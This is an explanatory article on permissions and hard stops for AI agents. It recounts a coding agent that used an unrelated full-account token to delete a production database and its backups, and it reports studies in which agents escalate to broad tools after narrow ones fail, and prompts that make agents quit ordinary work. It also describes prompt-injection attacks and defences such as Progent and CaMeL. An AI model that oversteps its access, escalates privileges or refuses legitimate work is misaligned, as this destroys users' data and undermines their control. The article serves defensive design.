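Nearly all these restrictions failed in an April 2026 case at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept his data with the cloud company Railway.

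The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it had authority over his entire Railway account. The agent used it in a single shell command, and about nine seconds later the live database and the volume's backups were gone.

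The agent then wrote a "confession" that included a guess that the deletion would affect only staging and a list of the rules it had broken. Like the Replit agent's talk of panic, this is weak evidence of why the model acted, but it does show that the rules were in the agent's text and did not stop the command.

Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane's post, published on Saturday 25 April, refers to a Friday afternoon and to the day after 23 April, which puts the deletion on Friday 24 April. ABC News, in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put it on Saturday, the day Crane published the post.

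They also disagree about what PocketOS lost, mainly because the situation changed. Crane wrote in his post that the newest backup he could recover was three months old and every booking since then was missing. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. He spent the day helping those companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

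But Railway had separate copies at another site. In Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company says it recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery on Sunday. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists significant data loss, which was true on Saturday, but the loss seems to have been temporary.

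Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. That doesn't include the wait before they connected; Crane's post describes more than 30 hours without an answer on whether the data could be recovered.

The table sets out each step and the safeguard that could have stopped it.

| Step | Safeguard that could have stopped it | Situation at the time |
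|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to delete a volume | None of the restrictions on permissions; written rules can only discourage it | Cursor and PocketOS both had rules, which failed |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | A closed-off environment with only the task's files, or a proxy that holds the token | The token was on Crane's machine |
| The old token still works | A short-lived credential | The token was long-lived |
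| A token for web domains can delete storage | Scope by operation | The token allowed every operation |
| A staging task reaches live data | Scope by environment | Railway offered this, but the token covered the whole account |
| The deletion happens at once | A delay before deletion becomes final | Railway had a 48-hour delay in its dashboard but not for this command |
| The backups disappear too | Backups that the same credential can't delete | Railway's offsite copies survived, but Crane didn't know about them |

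Crane writes that every Railway token has full power and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Railway replies that it already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, including one environment, but admits that its setup page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Both accounts can be largely right, because none of the three kinds of token Railway describes is limited to particular operations, such as managing domains. Railway's separate login system for outside apps does have finer permissions.

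Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through this route and now delays the deletion of backups too. It also recommends its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. Railway overstates the protection when it claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's designed tools, and it could do so again with any powerful token left on the machine.

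Crane wants services to require confirmation before destructive actions. One of his suggestions is to have the user type the volume's name, but an agent could easily do that itself. Approval by text message or email could work, as long as the agent can't read the messages.

A closed-off environment also has to be set up correctly. In 2026, several agents under test reached outside systems because people had misconfigured their isolation. Accidents like the PocketOS case also continued. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

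### Errors and planted instructions

Scoped permissions also help against attackers. A database checks the agent's credential before deleting anything, and it refuses a deletion that the credential doesn't allow, whether the agent misread a name, made a bad plan or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in an email. The developer therefore has to decide what the task needs but doesn't have to predict the attack.

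Deciding that in advance is difficult for a general-purpose agent, because its needs change with every request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a system that controls individual tool calls with deny-by-default rules. Each rule names a tool, the conditions its arguments must meet, and whether to allow or forbid the call. A rule for a banking agent might allow transfers only to people the customer has paid before. Ordinary software checks each call before it runs. If it refuses a call, it sends the agent a message so that the agent can try something else.

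The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. The first version of their paper reported that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41.2% to 2.2%. A later version reported 0% with handwritten rules, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks. The result is strong, but it covers attacks that the people writing the rules could anticipate.

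Progent can also have a language model write the rules from the user's request, which saves work but makes the safeguard depend partly on a model again. An attacker can't influence rules that the model writes before it reads any outside data, but rules updated during the task need more care.

Permissions that are reasonable on their own can also be dangerous in combination. An assistant may need to read private files and send email, and an attacker can use both permissions to steal a file. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CaMeL, a system that separates the user's commands from untrusted data.

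Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name and the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
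4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy.

An attacker who has written "send all files to me" in the notes may fool the second model, but that model can't call a tool or add a step to the program. The attacker could still replace Bob's address with another one. The last two steps matter because a policy can block sending a document to anyone who doesn't already have permission to read it, even though the program already included sending an email.

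CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. In the paper's first version, the figure was 67%, and the system used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) as an undefended agent. The guarantees cover which actions happen and where data goes, but not whether the data is true, so the agent can still pass on a false statement from a malicious email. Somebody also has to write the security policies that CaMeL enforces.

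The design is hardest to apply when an agent has to look at something before it can plan, such as the screen of a computer it is operating. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026), the trusted model writes a complete plan, with branches for what the screen might show, before the agent looks at the screen. Planted text then can't add new actions, but an attacker can alter the screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch, where the plan allows every step. On a test of computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

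## Delays and exceptions when a hard stop is wrong

Permissions strict enough to stop an attacker also block some of an agent's legitimate work, as CaMeL's lower scores showed. Hard stops in hospitals can likewise block legitimate treatment. In 2006 researchers in Philadelphia began a randomised trial of a hard stop on one pair of drugs, and an ethics board ended the trial early.

### The warfarin trial

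Patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In a Penn Medicine statement, Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions" known to matter.

Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them junior doctors, into two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together, which was the usual practice. In the other group, a pop-up window blocked the order. Strom and Schinnar (2011) reprint the window's text in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. It prohibited the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case the doctor had to call the pharmacy. Otherwise, a doctor ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first.

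The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could override it in two ways. They could make the phone call, or they could enter that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. The second override didn't involve a pharmacist, but clinicians used it for only seven alerts.

The researchers analysed 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered one. Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the same drug within 10 minutes, in 57.2% of cases with the hard stop and 13.5% without. Strom and Schinnar describe the hard-stop group as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure seems to refer to odds. The share of cases with a reorder was about half as high with the hard stop, at 42.8% compared with 86.5%.

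This measure is also only a rough guide to good prescribing. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, 78 of the 83 reorders in the hard-stop group were for warfarin. The alert's instructions were to stop the antibiotic and then order warfarin, so some of those 78 reorders may have followed them. If a doctor gave up on ordering a drug the patient needed, that would also have counted as a success.

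In the hard-stop group, 52 patients triggered an alert, and four of them went without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, one critically ill patient never got it as a preventive, and two missed warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six months. The board had originally questioned whether the trial was ethical because it thought the alert was sure to work and the control group would miss out.

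Accounts differ on whether the stop harmed anyone. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine said none of the four was harmed. But according to Fierce Healthcare, Strom told the Wall Street Journal's Health Blog that the stop "actually hurt people". He may have meant that three days without a necessary drug is an injury in itself, or at least a serious risk. Four patients are far too few to show that such delays are safe.

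David Bates, a patient safety researcher who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought delaying the antibiotic put these patients at greater risk than the interaction would have, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Nobody compared the delays with the bleeding the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear which mattered more. The alert's effect was also strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

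### Where hospitals want hard stops

Other hard stops have had mixed results too. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed the research on alerts that forbid an action or require a third party to override them. Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them, but 11 studies reported unintended consequences. Of 10 studies of users' reactions, three found poor acceptance and workarounds, according to HealthITAnalytics. In one study with good acceptance, the researchers attributed it to how rarely the stops appeared. No study had compared how many patients were harmed under hard and soft stops.

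There is little evidence on whether prescribing alerts in general help patients. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes (the abstract says 10), and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

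ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) advises hospitals to include doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, so that staff have less reason to work around them. Strom advised using hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. He gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

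ISMP does want a hard stop on orders for daily methotrexate tablets unless the prescriber confirms that the patient has cancer. People with arthritis take the drug once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them. ECRI's *take action on the top five themes identified during ismp consultations* identifies too few hard stops as a problem, because prescribing systems let staff continue without recording a patient's allergies and weight.

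A doctor can usually get past these stops in seconds by giving a diagnosis or a weight. Getting past the warfarin alert in Philadelphia required a judgement about urgency and a call to another department, so a wrong block lasted much longer.

### How many good actions a check blocks

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. A check catches 95.8% of the harmful calls and wrongly blocks 10% of the others. These rates come from Althoubi's test of shell commands and are only illustrative here.

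The check stops nearly all the harmful calls (10 × 0.958 = 9.6), but it also stops 9,990 × 0.10 = 999 good ones. Fewer than one in 100 of the calls it stops are harmful, because harmful calls are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were harmful, the same check would stop 96 of them and 990 good ones, or about 10 good calls for each harmful one.

The table applies other published rates to the original 10,000 calls. Two rows concern auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a second model checks each action. According to Anthropic's figures, given in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overreaching ones. In an outside stress test of 253 actions, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it wrongly blocked 19.8% and missed 81.0%.

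| Check | Harmful calls stopped, of 10 | Good calls blocked, of 9,990 | Good calls blocked per harmful call stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands, all checks | 9.6 | 999 | 104 |
| Shell commands, exact checks only | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's figures | 8.3 | 40 | 5 |
| Auto mode, outside stress test | 1.9 | About 1,980 | About 1,040 |

The last two rows describe the same product, so a developer should measure how a check performs on the agent's own work before relying on anyone else's rates. A stress test also contains far more borderline actions than ordinary use does.

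Whether 104 wrong blocks are too many depends on how much time each one wastes. If each wastes two minutes, the first check is worthwhile when the average harmful call would have done more damage than a loss of about three and a half hours. Deleting a live database would do far more damage than that, but overwriting a scratch file would not. If each wrong block delays something by a day, the check is worthwhile only when the average harmful call would have been worse than 104 days of delay.

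The arithmetic supports Althoubi's rule that a check should block outright only when it is almost never wrong, such as when it looks up whether a program exists. If a check has to guess, it should just give a warning when the agent can undo the action, and otherwise hold the call for a person who can answer quickly.

Holding an agent's tool calls for a person to approve works only if few calls are held. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

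If reviewers did no better with the 1,009 calls that the first check holds, they would refuse about 1.3 of the 9.6 harmful ones. Real reviewers may be more careful, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic was promoting its own product. People also seem to look harder at bigger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

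### Ways past a hard stop

Hospitals usually allow exceptions to a hard stop by requiring the prescriber to talk to someone else first. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a stop that a doctor can pass only after consulting a pharmacist or a medical specialist. Unlike having the prescriber type a reason, this adds a second person's knowledge.

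In an emergency, staff can override the stop, as they can on drug cabinets, and someone reviews the logged access afterwards. This avoids a dangerous delay, but the review comes too late to prevent an error. Review also works only if overrides are rare, because a reviewer can't easily find a dangerous override among hundreds of routine ones.

The Philadelphia alert told doctors the permitted way around it, but patients still went without their drugs. Strom thought doctors probably got distracted partway through and never called the pharmacy. KFF Health News' *Computer-Assisted Decisions Can Sometimes Cause Problems For Prescribing* likewise describes the ways around the stop as cumbersome or slow. After the trial, the hospitals relied on the pharmacist's call, which the order triggers, so the doctor doesn't have to remember to call. This is a weaker barrier, and about 300 patients a year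 still received both drugs, some for good reasons.

A hard stop could combine the two by blocking the order and notifying the pharmacist automatically. An agent's exception route can work the same way. Suppose a customer service agent can refund at most $500, and a customer is owed $640. The exception needs four parts.

- **A key that somebody else holds.** A supervisor approves the refund from an account that the agent can't use. In a deny-by-default system such as the one in *AC4A (2026)*, the supervisor can add a permission for this one refund and leave the cap in place.
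- **An expiry.** The approval covers one payment and lapses after an hour, say. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents (2026)* warns that a delayed operation may outlive the approval it was prepared under. By the next day, a colleague may already have paid the customer.
- **A record.** The log shows the exact call, who approved it, why, and whether the payment went out. It should include refusals as well, since a developer can't fix a bad rule without seeing the good calls it blocked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents (2026)* recommends judging such controls by their false denials, delays and burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.
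- **An error message that names the permitted route.** It might read: "Refused. $640 is over the $500 limit and no money was sent. To ask for an exception, call request_refund_review with the order number."

The review request should go into a supervisor's queue and stay there after the agent's session ends. Otherwise, if the agent moves on to another task, the customer is left waiting, as the patients were when their doctors got distracted.

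An exception should also cover only the blocked action. Auto mode has some "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, which the checking model should never approve. A user who wants such an action can run that one command personally or switch out of auto mode, but switching removes the check from everything else the agent does, as basic mode does on a pump. Many people choose a broad exception. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

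### What an agent does after a refusal

Agents often respond to an obstacle by trying another route, which can be more dangerous than the first, as it was at PocketOS. Anthropic describes a similar case among its own staff. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in 11 models. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, the agent had six tools that could all do the job, three with narrow powers and three with broad ones. When the agent used a narrow tool, the researchers sometimes returned a temporary fault, such as a connection error. They then counted how often the agent used a broad tool while a narrow one remained untried.

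Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but even good models did so more often after tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five scenarios, but in 13 more it switched to one after a single narrow tool failed, and in another 35 it switched after two failed. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools began to fail.

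These were connection errors, and an agent might behave differently after an explicit refusal. The agents also had permission to use the broad tools, so they broke no rule. Still, a developer who adds a hard stop to one tool should assume that the agent will try its other tools, and should check what those tools allow.

A clear refusal makes this less likely, just as a precise error message nearly ended the unsafe retries in Zheng and colleagues' database tests. The software can also limit the number of attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

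### Letting an agent quit

An agent that can't proceed safely needs an acceptable way to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of offering one in the prompt. They ran 12 models on 144 risky scenarios in which a well-meaning user leaves out something important. A language model simulated the tools, so the agents' actions had no real-world effects.

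In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent assumed the first was right and sent the money. When a second prompt mentioned that it could quit at any time, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. A third prompt required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, unless a safe step was still available. With that prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

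Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Mentioning the option raised safety by an average of 0.17 points. The detailed instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table compares the standard prompt with the detailed instruction for five of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Scenarios in which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
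| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of 0.03 understates how much quitting reduced helpfulness, because it includes open models that hardly ever quit. Among the six proprietary models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o's fell by 0.31. Part of the safety gain is automatic, because an agent that quits before doing anything risky gets full marks for safety.

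A bigger limitation of the test is that its scenarios were all chosen for their risks, so it can't measure how often an agent with this prompt would abandon ordinary work. An instruction to quit whenever the agent can't rule out harm could halt many harmless jobs. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and suggest that a better agent would ask a question first.

Telling an agent it can quit is also only an instruction, so it can't replace a hard stop, but it gives the agent something to do after one. A developer can add a tool that ends the task and reports what the agent finished, what it left undone and what it needs. The developer should count such a report as a good result when quitting was justified, or any later training and testing will favour agents that keep going when they should stop.

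### The price of strict permissions

Newer research tries to reduce how often agents need exceptions. *PRISM (2026)* removes tools experimentally to find which ones a task needs, then builds a narrow role from the results. It cut the permissions in each role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks. The "blast radius", a measure of how much damage an agent could do, fell from 100% with full permissions to 15.9%. The 78.2% completion rate doesn't by itself show how much the restrictions reduced performance, because it isn't a comparison with performance before them.

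Another approach is to train agents to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026) report in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* that this training reduced unnecessary use of authority by 6.99 percentage points across 400 tasks without loss of capability. They say it should supplement permission checks, not replace them.

It is reasonable to worry that restrictions make agents less useful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning (2026)* notes that broad permissions help agents finish tasks, and that an estimate of what a task needs can be too narrow. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although keen users may have adopted it first. Too many interruptions also weaken safety because they lead users to turn the checks off.

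The opposing argument is that people can usually recover from a refusal but may not be able to undo a harmful action. Bonagiri and colleagues' results support this for ambiguous, high-stakes requests. A person can answer the question about the Bitcoin address in a minute, but nobody can reverse the transfer. This argument seems the stronger of the two for most software work, because an agent that stops wrongly can normally resume where it left off.

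But a refusal can be remedied only if someone acts on it in time. If an agent stops at two in the morning and nobody reads its report until nine, blocking a backup or a supplier payment may do more harm than the error the check was meant to prevent. Each held call therefore needs a deadline, a named person to answer it, and a second person who gets the request if the first doesn't reply.
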